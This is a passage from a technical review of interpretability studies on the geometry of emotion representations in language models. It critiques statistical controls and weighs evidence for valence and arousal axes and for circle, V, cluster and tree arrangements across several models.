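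There may also be no smooth shape to find. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the fixed vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the number of points within a small radius r grows roughly in proportion to r^d. In several open models, they frequently found tokens whose surroundings depart from such regular growth, even by a looser standard than a manifold requires. The whole vocabulary includes word fragments, punctuation and code, so a small family such as the months could still lie on a smooth curve, particularly in later layers. Smoothness therefore has to be tested for each family.

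### What shuffling the labels can establish

The most common safeguard is a permutation test that shuffles the emotion names. This is good at ruling out chance, but shuffling removes the relation between emotions and positions entirely, so almost any real relation will pass the test.

A model's map of emotions can align with the human circle at a very low p-value even if the model hasn't learned the circle. For example, people might place 20 emotions evenly around a circle, while a model represents only whether each one is pleasant or unpleasant. The model has no information about arousal or degree of pleasantness, so its map consists of two points with ten emotions on each. Procrustes alignment with the human circle would still give an R² of 0.41, and shuffling the emotions would match that fit only about once in 9,200 attempts.

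Tiblias and colleagues checked whether their scaling method imposes its shapes on the data. They took the best shape for each task, shuffled the labels and scored the fit on held-out texts. The table shows their scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct converted back to stress, where zero is a perfect fit.

| What the labels describe | Best shape | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season of a date | Clusters | 0.004 | 0.37 |
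| How often an event occurs | Logarithmic line | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Length of an event | Logarithmic line | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Historical event | Semicircle | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Date | Circle | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Time of day | Circle | 0.30 | 0.37 |

For most tasks, stress is much lower with the true labels than with shuffled ones, so Tiblias and colleagues are right that the method alone doesn't produce these fits. Time of day is a clear exception. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its stress was 0.35 with the true labels and 0.38 with shuffled ones, so the "best shape" for this task hardly describes the activations.

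Passing the test also doesn't single out a shape. In a separate comparison on resampled data from the same Llama model, the stress for dates was 0.10 for a circle, 0.12 for a semicircle and 0.16 for a straight line, all far below 0.37. The shuffle shows that the activations contain information about the date, but only the comparison between shapes favours the circle.

Comparisons of distance matrices can also mislead, because an ordinary significance test would treat the 190 distances between 20 emotions as independent. By that standard, a correlation of 0.14 between two matrices is significant at the 5% level. But suppose some emotions are more unusual than others, so that the distance between emotions i and j is aᵢ + aⱼ in one matrix and bᵢ + bⱼ in the other. The correlation between the matrices then equals the correlation between the 20 values of a and the 20 values of b. If the 20 values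 are independent, that correlation must reach 0.44 to be significant at the same level.

The Mantel test avoids this error by shuffling the emotion names in one matrix, so that each emotion's row and column move together. Every shuffled matrix keeps its unusual emotions, so the test compares the real correlation with the right range of chance results. However, the test still shuffles labels, so a correlation would pass if both matrices merely separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions.

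### Stronger controls

**Leaving out concepts.** A linear map can usually fit 171 emotion vectors even to random ratings, so a good fit to valence means little unless the map also predicts ratings for emotions left out of the fitting. Leaving out one emotion at a time is a fairly easy test, because a map fitted to "happy" can predict the rating for "cheerful" from their similarity. Leaving out a whole family, such as every word for fear, tests whether the map extends to emotions unlike those used to fit it.

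**Unrelated concepts.** The nonsense categories are an easy way to test whether a pipeline produces the same figure from any input. But random words are a weak control, because almost any real family of concepts is better organised. A set of professions or foods, with as many concepts and texts as the emotions, is a stricter one. A study of how activations move through stories, discussed later, includes a control domain for this reason. If professions produce the same arch as emotions, emotion isn't needed to explain the arch.

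A researcher can simulate a flat, shapeless cloud with the same number of points and the same variance in each direction as the real data, then run the whole analysis on it. This would help with Marchetti's ring of fossil teeth, which depended on cosine distance. Cosine distance makes any cloud in a plane around the origin look like a circle. Marchetti cites as further support that the cosine distances pile up at both extremes, as they would for points on a circle, but two components hold about 94% of the variance of the teeth, so a flat cloud would probably show the same pile-up. A test for a horseshoe needs a different simulation, in which the points follow a single ordering and their similarity falls along it at the rate seen in the real data.

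PCA alone can't distinguish some very different shapes. Dyer and Kording show this with three sets of points that have the same principal components: a single oval cloud, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. A paper that claims to find a ring should therefore report how well a line, an arch, a filled disc and separate clusters fit the same held-out data. For emotions, the comparison should also include a horseshoe based on valence alone. If two shapes fit about equally well, the data are not enough to choose between them.

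**Interventions.** Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the activations within the low-dimensional subspace their method had found. The model's answers became less accurate, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in randomly chosen subspaces had no detectable effect until they had about 100 dimensions. The model therefore relies on information in the fitted subspace. But noise would disrupt a ring, a line or a set of clusters, so this result doesn't show which shape the activations form. Testing the shape requires moving activations to chosen points along it.

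## Do emotion representations follow valence and arousal?

If a model arranges emotions as people do, its emotion vectors should vary most along directions that match human ratings of valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues found roughly this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later studies found a valence direction in every model they examined, though not at every layer. Evidence for an arousal direction is weaker and varies with the list of emotions, the texts and the layer studied.

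### The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues applied PCA to the 171 emotion vectors from one layer. An emotion's position on a component is the dot product of its vector with the component's direction. PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and PC2 runs from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones.

Russell and Mehrabian's ratings cover 45 of the 171 emotions. Across these 45, PC1 scores correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasure, and PC2 scores at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Squaring these correlations shows that pleasure ratings account for about 66% of the variation in PC1 scores among these words, and arousal ratings for about 44% of the variation in PC2 scores.

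Hollowell points out that the paper gives two different pairs of variance shares. One caption gives 26% for PC1 and 15% for PC2, while the axis labels give 27% and 14%, and both pairs add up to 41%. Both components are large, since each would hold only about 0.6% if the variance were spread evenly over the 170 dimensions that 171 centred vectors can span.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the result "particularly surprising". They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, might show a similar structure if given the same stories or even just the emotion words. They treat the match as a sanity check that the vectors encode emotional content. This seems right, because stories about joy and grief differ in valence whoever reads them, and almost any system that represents their meaning should separate them.

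### The replication on Gemma

In Hollowell's replication on Gemma-2-27B, the first three components at layer 31 of 46 explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. PC1 correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.85), and PC2 correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of arousal (0.48 to 0.80). The intervals come from resampling the 45 rated emotions 10,000 times. Claude's correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 fall inside them, so the differences between the models could be due to which words happen to have ratings.

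Two checks make the match more convincing. PC1 correlated only weakly with arousal (−0.13), and PC2 hardly correlated with valence (−0.02). If the components had been rotated by 45°, as Russell noted the human axes could be, each would have correlated with both ratings. Hollowell also shuffled the emotion names 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as strong as either of the real ones.

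Claude's correlation for valence may be higher than Gemma's because its emotions are more clearly separated. In the published plot for Claude, there is a gap between the most pleasant emotions and the rest, while Gemma's positive emotions blend into the others. Two well-separated groups in the right order can produce a high correlation even if the emotions within each group are poorly ordered. Hollowell inferred this from the plot because Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores.

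Gemma-2-27B wasn't trained as an assistant, so its result also suggests that such training isn't necessary for this geometry. Jeong compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of small models. In five model families, the similarities between emotions had almost the same ranking in both versions, with correlations of 0.92 or more. In a sixth, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3, instruction tuning changed the geometry substantially.

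### Why arousal did not count as replicated

Although 0.67 is almost exactly Anthropic's figure for arousal, Hollowell does not count the arousal axis as replicated because it failed both of the study's requirements, which were to hold up across different numbers of emotions and across different depths in the network. The valence axis met both.

Hollowell got the figure of 0.67 by running a PCA on all 171 vectors and then selecting the 45 rated emotions. When Hollowell ran the PCA on only those 45, arousal no longer lined up with PC2. The same happened for about two-thirds of random sets of 27 emotions. The median correlation between PC2 and arousal was 0.43, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.65.

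The layer mattered as much. With the sign of PC2 defined the same way across layers, its correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. The correlation stayed positive from layer 27 on and peaked at 0.74 at layer 38.

Arousal was still represented in the layers where PC2 predicted it poorly. At layer 26, PC2 and PC3 together predicted arousal with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.41 for PC2 alone. Arousal information lay in the plane of the two components, but neither was closely aligned with it. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude, where arousal was represented by a mixture of PC2 and PC3 that varied by layer.

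PCA is prone to this when two components have similar variances. Suppose that arousal and some other property each vary along their own direction, and that the two directions are perpendicular. Let their variances over the chosen emotions be a and b, and their covariance c. The leading component in their plane is then tilted away from arousal by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

With Gemma's variances for PC2 and PC3, a = 13.4 and b = 11.6. If the two properties are uncorrelated, c is zero and the component points exactly along arousal. If a new list of emotions gives them a correlation of 0.07, c is about 0.87 and the component tilts by 22°. Two unrelated properties would have a correlation at least that large by chance in more than half of random 45-word lists. A list with fewer sleepy and calm words could also reduce arousal's variance below that of the other property, which would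 make arousal PC3.

Valence is less affected because PC1 has about twice the variance of PC2 (26.7 versus 13.4). With these variances, the same correlation of 0.07 would tilt PC1 by only 6°.

### What a component's name leaves out

The claim that PC2 is arousal therefore applies only to one list of emotions at one layer. The activations can contain the same information about arousal even when PC2 is something else. Hollowell found that a regression combining several components reached a correlation of 0.89 with arousal, although a regression has an advantage because it uses the ratings to choose its weights.

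The name "arousal" also leaves out whatever else PC2 measures. In Gemma, the emotions at the active end of PC2 are "playful", "outraged" and "indignant", and those at the other end are "nostalgic", "serene" and "depressed". Terror is surely as activated a state as playfulness, but "terrified" and "frightened" stand out at the unpleasant end of PC1. PC2 might be as much about whether an emotion is directed at other people as about arousal. We can't tell from the correlation which reading is right, because nobody has compared PC2 with ratings of whether emotions are directed at other people. The correlation also depends on whose arousal ratings are used. It was 0.64 with NRC-VAD, which covers 161 of the emotions, and 0.50 with ratings that Warriner and colleagues published in 2013.

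Van der Ben and colleagues' results show that valence can have the same problem. When Gemma-4-E4B processed stories it had generated, the correlation between PC1 and valence was 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17. The overall arrangement of emotions changed far less. Linear CKA, which is 1 when two layers have the same arrangement, was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers. Probably the model still represented valence at layer 17, but some other difference between the emotions had become larger. Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that the information survives, though they did not look for it in the later components.

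Apertus-8B showed the opposite pattern. PC1 had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, then reached 0.72 on Apertus's stories and 0.76 on Gemma's. On Gemma's stories, the correlation stayed between 0.089 and 0.091 from layer 2 to layer 10, which suggests that one direction unrelated to valence dominated all those layers. A few very large coordinates could produce this, but van der Ben and colleagues did not test for them.

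These peaks come from searching every layer. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that relative depth, the main axis's correlations with valence on the two sets of stories are 0.69 and 0.57 in Apertus, but 0.02 and 0.10 in Gemma-4-E4B. A researcher who looked only there would have concluded that Gemma-4-E4B's main axis was unrelated to valence.

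### Other models and other texts

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, seem at first to contradict Hollowell. They collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B for the 27 emotions in GoEmotions. PC1 alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence at the best layer, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Their ratings came from the model itself, which they had asked to rate each emotion word. (They then fitted a valence–arousal plane by regression, which the next section discusses.)

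Hollowell attributes the difference to the number of emotions. With 27 emotions, Gemma's correlations with arousal were mostly between 0.19 and 0.65, a range that includes 0.54. The number of emotions is therefore enough to explain the difference, though the Reddit comments or the model's own ratings may also have contributed.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the material much more widely. They gave three models that accept both text and images material from seven sources: stories by three language models, two collections of photographed faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. They used only six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise).

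| Study | Model | Emotions | Material | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 (45 rated) | Stories by Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B | 171 (45 rated) | Stories by Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | Stories by either model | 0.72 to 0.83 (best layers) | 0.17 to 0.45 (best layers) |
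| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | Reddit comments | 0.89 (best layer) | 0.54 (best of any component) |
| Xing and colleagues | Three vision-language models | 6 | Stories and images | 0.90 (median) | 0.58 (median) |

Every study found that emotion representations match valence more closely than they match arousal. The figures are not directly comparable across studies, because the number of emotions and the choice of layer differ widely.

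Results for arousal seem to depend more on the material than on the model. In Xing and colleagues' study, the average correlation between PC2 and arousal ranged from 0.22 for artificial portraits to 0.89 for RAF-DB, one of the face collections. For any one source, the highest and lowest of the three models differed by 0.19 on average. Stories alone gave averages of 0.28, 0.55 and 0.80, depending on which language model wrote them. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that results for arousal depended on who wrote the stories.

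Comparing all the distances between emotions, rather than just two components, gives the same result. The rankings of these distances had a median correlation of 0.95 between different models with the same source, but only 0.66 between different sources with the same model.

With only six emotions, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and most of the arousal correlations fall short of that. Even a high correlation can mislead. RAF-DB gave the best match for arousal but the worst for valence, at 0.53, and its disgust vectors are odd. Of the 50 RAF-DB images that Xing and colleagues found closest to the disgust vector in one model, Qwen3-VL, 46% showed happy faces, 44% neutral ones and only 8% disgusted ones.

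Evidence for valence also comes from a test that doesn't depend on ratings of emotion words. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) computed centroids for nine emotions, from about 50 short narratives each, and used PC1 of the centroids to score unrelated sentences as positive or negative. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a positive sentence scored higher than a negative one about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on labelled examples did only slightly better, with PC1 reaching 93% of its performance. Radwan reports that the same procedure finds a valence axis in image and sound systems and in brain recordings.

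Choi and Weber found significant alignment between their emotion maps and human ratings at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. However, a strong match on valence alone could pass their test.

### Do similar vectors respond to the same text?

The vectors in the main studies come from stories that a language model wrote on request, so their arrangement could be specific to such stories. Hollowell tested whether the same arrangement appears in ordinary documents. For each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions, the test compares the cosine similarity of the two vectors with the correlation, across tokens, between the activations' projections onto them. As mentioned earlier, this test gave a correlation of 0.907.

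Two variations barely changed the correlation. It was 0.895 when Hollowell subtracted each document's average, to check whether the result came only from some documents being more emotional than others. It was 0.894 after excluding every token where any emotion was in its top 1%. The largest mismatches were among unpleasant, low-arousal near-synonyms, whose vectors point in similar directions but tend to be active at different times.

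The test covers 723 of the 47,274 documents, or about 3% of the tokens. Hollowell had stored token-by-token values only for the documents that activated some emotion vector most strongly. These documents probably contain far more emotional variation than ordinary text, so the figure for the whole collection could be lower.

As noted earlier, a high correlation is also partly built into the calculation. The correlation between the projections onto two emotion vectors v and w is

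vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If activations varied equally in every direction, this would be exactly the cosine similarity of v and w, whatever the vectors represented. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the result was not guaranteed, but we don't know how high it would be for vectors unrelated to emotion.

A good control, which Hollowell does not report, would be to apply the same random rotation to all 171 vectors. This would keep every cosine similarity but point the vectors in directions unrelated to emotion. If the rotated vectors also scored about 0.9, the test would not be evidence about emotion. As it stands, the result shows that the vectors' geometry carries over to human-written text, at least in emotional passages. It is not direct evidence about valence and arousal, because it uses the full vectors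 rather than the two components.

### The variance that two axes leave out

PC1 and PC2 leave about 59% of the variance among Claude's emotion vectors unexplained, and about 60% among Gemma's. The figure is 25–45% in the study by Xing and colleagues, but that study has only six vectors, which span at most five dimensions once centred. Even if their variance were spread equally across all five, the first two components would leave only 60% unexplained.

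Valence and arousal explain less of the variance than the components do, because the components match human ratings imperfectly. In Claude, the ratings account for about 66% of a component that holds 27% of the variance and 44% of one that holds 14%, or roughly 24% of the total variance. The same calculation gives 20% for Gemma. Both estimates are rough, because the 45 rated words may not be typical and the calculation omits anything the ratings would explain in later components.

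With 1,200 stories per emotion, random error in the centroids should be small, so most of the remaining variance probably reflects consistent differences between the sets of stories. Some may be features of the writing, such as pace or setting, and others may be aspects of emotion that valence and arousal don't capture. Dominance is an obvious candidate, since Russell and Mehrabian's ratings include it. Hollowell suggests testing whether dominance matches PC3 but has not done so.

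Reichman and colleagues do report an axis that looks like dominance. They named each component in Llama 3.1 8B according to the order of nine emotion centroids along it:

- PC1 looked like valence, with happiness, surprise and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other.
- PC2 looked like dominance, with fear and sadness opposite happiness and surprise.
- PC3 looked like a difference between approaching something and avoiding it, with excitement, happiness and envy opposite anger and fear.
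- PC4 might be arousal, with surprise and fear opposite happiness and neutral sentences.

The order of the emotions along each of the first three components was fairly stable from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80, so the components seem real. Reichman and colleagues found similar stability in two other model families.

The names are much less secure, because they come from looking at nine emotions and not from a comparison with human ratings. Happiness and fear are at opposite ends of each of the first three components, so any of the three could be called valence based on those two emotions alone. The name for PC3 is also doubtful because the component groups anger with fear, while many psychologists regard anger as an emotion of approach, since angry people tend to confront what angers them.

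Dominance is especially hard to distinguish from valence in language. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted an axis for each to human ratings of 13,915 English words. Both axes have "wonderful" among the words at the positive end and words for harm or suffering at the negative end. Comparing anger with fear would be a better test. Both are unpleasant and high in arousal, but people generally rate anger as more dominant, so a real dominance axis should separate them, while an axis that merely duplicates valence should not.

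## Do emotions form a circle, a V or a set of clusters?

A valence axis and a weaker arousal axis are compatible with several arrangements of emotions. On a circle, some strongly pleasant and some strongly unpleasant emotions are calm, and the middle is empty. On a V, neutral states sit at the bottom, and every strongly pleasant or unpleasant emotion is also high in arousal. Clusters have gaps between families such as fear and anger, wherever those families lie. Researchers have reported all three in language models, as well as a tree in which specific emotions branch off from general ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which emotions they included and how they measured distance.

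### The V

Choi and Weber mapped 20 categories in Gemma-2-9B and 16 in Mistral-7B, using classifier accuracies as distances. In their two-dimensional maps, the categories form a V, with joy, love and gratitude along one arm, sadness, anger and disgust along the other, and neutral comments near the vertex. The V appeared in nearly all of Gemma's layers and in all but the early layers of Mistral. The map for LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model trained to follow instructions, was similar.

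The matches with human ratings at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of the LLaMA model's 80 don't show that the shape is a V. The ratings come from ANEW, which covers only 17 of the 28 GoEmotions categories, so each test compared at most 17 points, and a ring could have passed too. Choi and Weber did not compare how well a V, a ring and a straight line fit the same map.

The choice of emotions also favours a V. GoEmotions has no category for calm, boredom, tiredness or sleepiness. Relief, one of its calmer categories, dropped out because all three models recognised it too rarely. The neutral category stayed in and forms the vertex. With so few calm emotions on the map, a circle would look much like a V.

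To look for curvature, Choi and Weber compared MDS, which keeps straight-line distances, with Isomap, which measures distances along paths through neighbouring points. Isomap preserved neighbourhoods clearly better only for one-dimensional maps, with a median gain in trustworthiness of 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With two to eight dimensions, the average gain in Gemma never exceeded 0.024, and in Mistral it was usually slightly negative.

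They suggest that Isomap gains in one dimension because it unrolls the V into a line. But a linear method works equally well for most Vs. If the arms meet at a right angle, PC1 runs across the V from side to side, and projecting onto it leaves the emotions in the same order as unrolling would. The arms overlap in the projection only if the angle between them is less than about 55°, so either the V is narrow or something else explains the gain. Part of the gain may come from the slight advantage, mentioned earlier, that Isomap gets from tuning its number of neighbours. Running both methods on a shapeless cloud would show how large a gain to expect without a V.

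The path lengths are also hard to interpret. Choi and Weber divided each path length by the corresponding straight-line distance. For comparison, this ratio is 1.41 between the tips of a right-angled V. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, it ran from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. A true geodesic can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so no ratio should fall below 1, but some of Mistral's do.

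Some paths are shorter than the straight line between their endpoints because path lengths are sums of entries in a table of how separable each pair of emotions is, while straight-line distances come from the MDS map. When distance is measured by separability, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Suppose a classifier tells joy from love with 60% accuracy, love from gratitude with 60%, and joy from gratitude with 90%. On the scale 2 × accuracy − 1, which Choi and Weber used in one of their checks, the distances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so going from joy to gratitude through love is half as long as going directly. Low accuracies like these were more common in Mistral, where the average was about 55% in the weakest layers.

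Ratios well above 1 don't require curvature either. If all the emotions were equally far apart, the path between any two without a direct link would be at least twice the straight-line distance. The participation ratios discussed earlier, such as 17 out of a possible 19 in Gemma, suggest that Choi and Weber's distances were close to equal.

This near-equality seems to come more from the method than from the model. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applies Anthropic's recipe to six models in the Gemma 2 family. The two 9-billion-parameter versions had participation ratios of only 7.3 and 7.6, out of a maximum of 170 for the 171 emotions. Including more emotions would normally raise the ratio, but Hollowell also used stories instead of Reddit comments and removed components of neutral text, which may explain part of the difference.

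Choi and Weber also tested whether the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the next was larger than shuffled distances would produce. It was in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. This supports one prominent axis in those layers, probably valence, but a V shape requires two axes.

### Could the V be a horseshoe?

A single ordering can appear as an arch if similarity levels off for items far apart in the ordering, as classifier accuracies do. Valence alone could therefore have produced Choi and Weber's V. Diaconis and colleagues note that psychologists call this arch the Guttman effect, and that ecologists found an example in a survey of Belgium, where the arch followed altitude.

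An arch can also hide a real second dimension. According to the review *Manifold learning* (2023), some mapping methods turn a long, thin strip of points into a parabola, because the second component repeats the long direction instead of showing the short one. Methods based on local similarity do this to an evenly filled rectangle once it is more than twice as long as it is wide. So if a model's emotions vary much more in valence than in arousal, an arch on the map doesn't show that arousal is missing.

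As before, the test is whether the second axis still tracks arousal when the strength of valence is held fixed. Choi and Weber do not discuss a horseshoe or report this test. One grouping they describe is at least consistent with a horseshoe. Sadness lies in the same part of the map as anger, even though people rate anger much higher in arousal.

Hollowell's replication on Gemma-2-27B reports figures that allow a rough version of the test, on a map from PCA. PC2 had a correlation of 0.24 with the strength of valence across the 171 emotions, and of 0.64 with NRC-VAD's arousal ratings across 161 of them. The partial correlation measures how closely PC2 follows arousal after removing what each shares with strength:

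partial r = (r(P, A) − r(P, S) · r(A, S)) / √((1 − r(P, S)²)(1 − r(A, S)²))

Here P is the position on PC2, A is arousal and S is the strength of valence. Only r(A, S) is unknown, and the partial correlation is at least 0.61 for any value it could take. Arousal therefore explains at least 37% of the variation in PC2 that strength does not explain. The two correlations cover slightly different sets of emotions, but the margin is wide enough to conclude that PC2 is not just a horseshoe in this model at this layer.

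That doesn't rule out an artifact in Choi and Weber's V, because Hollowell's map doesn't use a distance that levels off. Choi and Weber's own check with cosine distance is a better test. At small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so it would not bend a single ordering into this kind of arch. They report clear clusters of related emotions and significant alignment with human ratings on the cosine-distance maps, but they don't say whether the V is still there.

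Choi and Weber also found a V in brain recordings of 123 people watching video clips, most of them emotional. They take this as a sign that models and people may organise emotion in similar ways. But they again calculated the distances between emotions from classifier accuracies, and some of the clips were neutral, so the method could have produced the V in both cases.

### The circle

Sun and colleagues started from the 27 emotions in GoEmotions. For each emotion, they averaged the last-token activations, subtracted the average for neutral comments, and applied PCA to the resulting vectors. They then used ridge regression to find the combination of components that best predicts the model's own ratings of the emotion words, by minimising

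|Zβ − y|² + λ|β|²

where Z contains the emotions' positions on the components, y contains the ratings, and β contains the weights. The last term discourages large weights. They fitted valence and arousal separately and adjusted the two directions to make them perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 8B, positions on the fitted axes had a correlation of 0.97 with the model's valence ratings and 0.87 with its arousal ratings. Plotted on these axes, the 27 emotions formed a rough ring.

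Much of that ring probably comes from the ratings. If the axes reproduced the ratings perfectly, the map would be a plot of the ratings, and with correlations of 0.97 and 0.87 it is close to one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the regression aligns the axes with the ratings by construction, but describe the circle as "not strictly guaranteed by the method". This is true, because the activations must contain enough information to reproduce the ratings, but 27 ratings are easy to fit. Ordinary regression on 20 components unrelated to arousal would on average give a squared correlation of 20/26, or a correlation of about 0.88. Using fewer components or a stronger penalty would lower this figure.

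When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with human ones from NRC-VAD, the fit for arousal in Llama rose to 0.95. They conclude that the model's ratings are coherent with people's. But the comparison also shows that 27 ratings determine a direction only loosely. They report only that the cosine similarity between the arousal directions from the two sets of ratings was above 0.65 at every layer, which allows angles of up to 49°.

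A test on new words is more informative. Across 44,728 words in NRC-VAD, positions on the valence axis correlated at 0.71 with human ratings at the best layer, while those on the arousal axis correlated at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower figure to arousal's dependence on context, which isolated words lack. This is plausible, since they built the axes from whole comments, but arousal, the circle's vertical axis, still has little independent support.

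The circularity score measures how closely the points fit a ring. It is their average distance from the centre of the best-fitting circle, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. The score has no upper limit because the standard deviation approaches zero as the points approach a perfect ring. The table compares the reported scores with values calculated for two ideal shapes.

| Arrangement | Circularity |
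|---|---|
| Five points on a right-angled V | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 3.13 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, layer 24 | 2.76 |

The V scores higher than any of the models because its points lie close to an arc, and the score doesn't measure whether the points go all the way round. The two Qwen models score about the same as a filled disc would.

Better evidence against a V comes from maps that don't use ratings to choose their axes. In Hollowell's PCA of Gemma-2-27B, all four corners of the plane contain emotions: pleasant and activated ("excited", "cheerful"), unpleasant and activated ("outraged", "nervous"), pleasant and calm ("loving", "hopeful"), and unpleasant and calm ("depressed", "sullen"). A V would leave the two calm corners empty. Some placements don't make sense, however, such as "tormented" on the calm side. Sofroniew and colleagues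 describe Claude's layout as "coarsely reproducing" the human circle. Neither study tests whether the middle is empty, so their results fit a filled disc at least as well as a ring. Russell also thought a filled disc was a better image than a circle.

### Ten families

Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the 171 emotion vectors into groups with k-means. This method assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They tried several numbers of groups and present the result for ten. One group contains joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and another anger, hostility and frustration. The groups are sensible, but k-means would return ten groups even if the vectors were spread out without gaps, so this result doesn't show that emotions form separate clusters.

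A better test is whether the groups stay the same when k-means starts from different random centres. Hollowell ran this test on Gemma-2-27B and compared the partitions with the adjusted Rand index. Let T be the number of pairs of emotions that are together in both partitions, and let A and B be the numbers of pairs that are together in each. By chance, T would be about E = A × B / (number of all pairs). Then

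ARI = (T − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

A score of 1 means identical partitions, and a score near 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, suppose one partition is {joy, delight, calm} and {fear, panic, grief}, and the other moves calm to the second group. Then T = 4, A = 6 and B = 7. With 15 pairs in all, E = 2.8 and the score is 1.2/3.7 = 0.32. (A single move matters far less with 171 emotions.)

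Across 50 random starts, the average score was 0.686 and the lowest was 0.467. Ten well-separated families would usually give nearly the same partition every time, so at least some of the boundaries are arbitrary. Emotions such as "infatuated", "embarrassed" and "bored" changed families most often, while typical examples of joy, anger and fear stayed together. There could still be natural groups. If there were six, for instance, k-means would have to split some to make ten, and might split them differently each time. Repeating the test with other numbers of groups would help settle this.

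The instability also limits comparisons between models. Gemma's partitions agreed with Claude's published groups almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average score of 0.660. In the study of six Gemma models, Hollowell found scores of 0.66 to 0.72 within a model and 0.53 to 0.81 between models. A difference between two models' emotion families is therefore weak evidence that the models organise emotions differently.

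Hollowell also counted how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own family. In Gemma-2-27B, the average was 76%, with 95% for anger and 28% for a family of weary states. The weary family has only four members, so at most three of the ten neighbours could belong to it, and 28% is close to the maximum of 30%. The high average isn't strong evidence of gaps between families, because most points in a continuous cloud cut into ten regions would also have most of their nearest neighbours in their own region.

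Individual comments suggest that the gaps between emotions, if there are any, are not empty. Choi and Weber found that comments the model had misclassified lie closer to the boundary between the two emotions involved. Their analysis of Gemma-2-9B included 8,748 misclassified comments and 3,858 correctly classified ones. Some of the errors may reflect doubtful human labels, but many comments clearly lie between categories.

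### A tree built from the model's answers

Families may also contain smaller families. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for such a hierarchy in models' outputs. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences expressing varied emotions and added the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to each. They then recorded the probability that the model under study gave to each of 135 emotion words as the next word. If Y(n, a) is the probability of word a after sentence n, then

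C(a, b) = Σ Y(n, a) · Y(n, b)

is large when the same sentences make both words likely. Word a becomes a child of word b if two conditions hold. C(a, b) must exceed a fraction t of a's total, which is the sum of C(a, i) over all words i. It must also be a larger fraction of a's total than of b's. Suppose, for example, that C(optimism, joy) is 4, the total for optimism is 10, the total for joy is 40, and t is 0.3. The fractions are 0.4 and 0.1, so optimism becomes a child of joy.

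GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. The trees for Llama 3.1 grew larger and deeper as the model size increased from 8 billion to 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and related emotions tended to share a parent. The correlation between the trees' groups and a human "emotion wheel", which sorts the words into six broad categories, was 0.38 for the 8-billion model, 0.64 for the 70-billion model and 0.51 for the 405-billion model. These figures only partly support Okawa and colleagues' claim that larger models align better with the wheel.

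The direction of a branch doesn't reliably show which emotion is more general. C(a, b) is the same in both fractions, so only the two totals differ, and the parent is always the word with the larger total. A word's total mostly reflects how much probability the model assigns it across all the sentences. Joy may therefore be the parent of optimism because it is a more general emotion, or just because it is a more common word.

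The same rule recovered the categories of a standard wheel of wine aromas, so it seems to be a good way to find groups of related words in general, but it may not describe activations. Okawa and colleagues also clustered the models' internal representations, and found that those groups diverged from psychological frameworks. They treat this as a reason to prefer their tree, but it is also a reason not to use the tree as evidence about geometry. The families in Claude and Gemma look more intuitive, perhaps because the emotion vectors came from stories with balanced topics.

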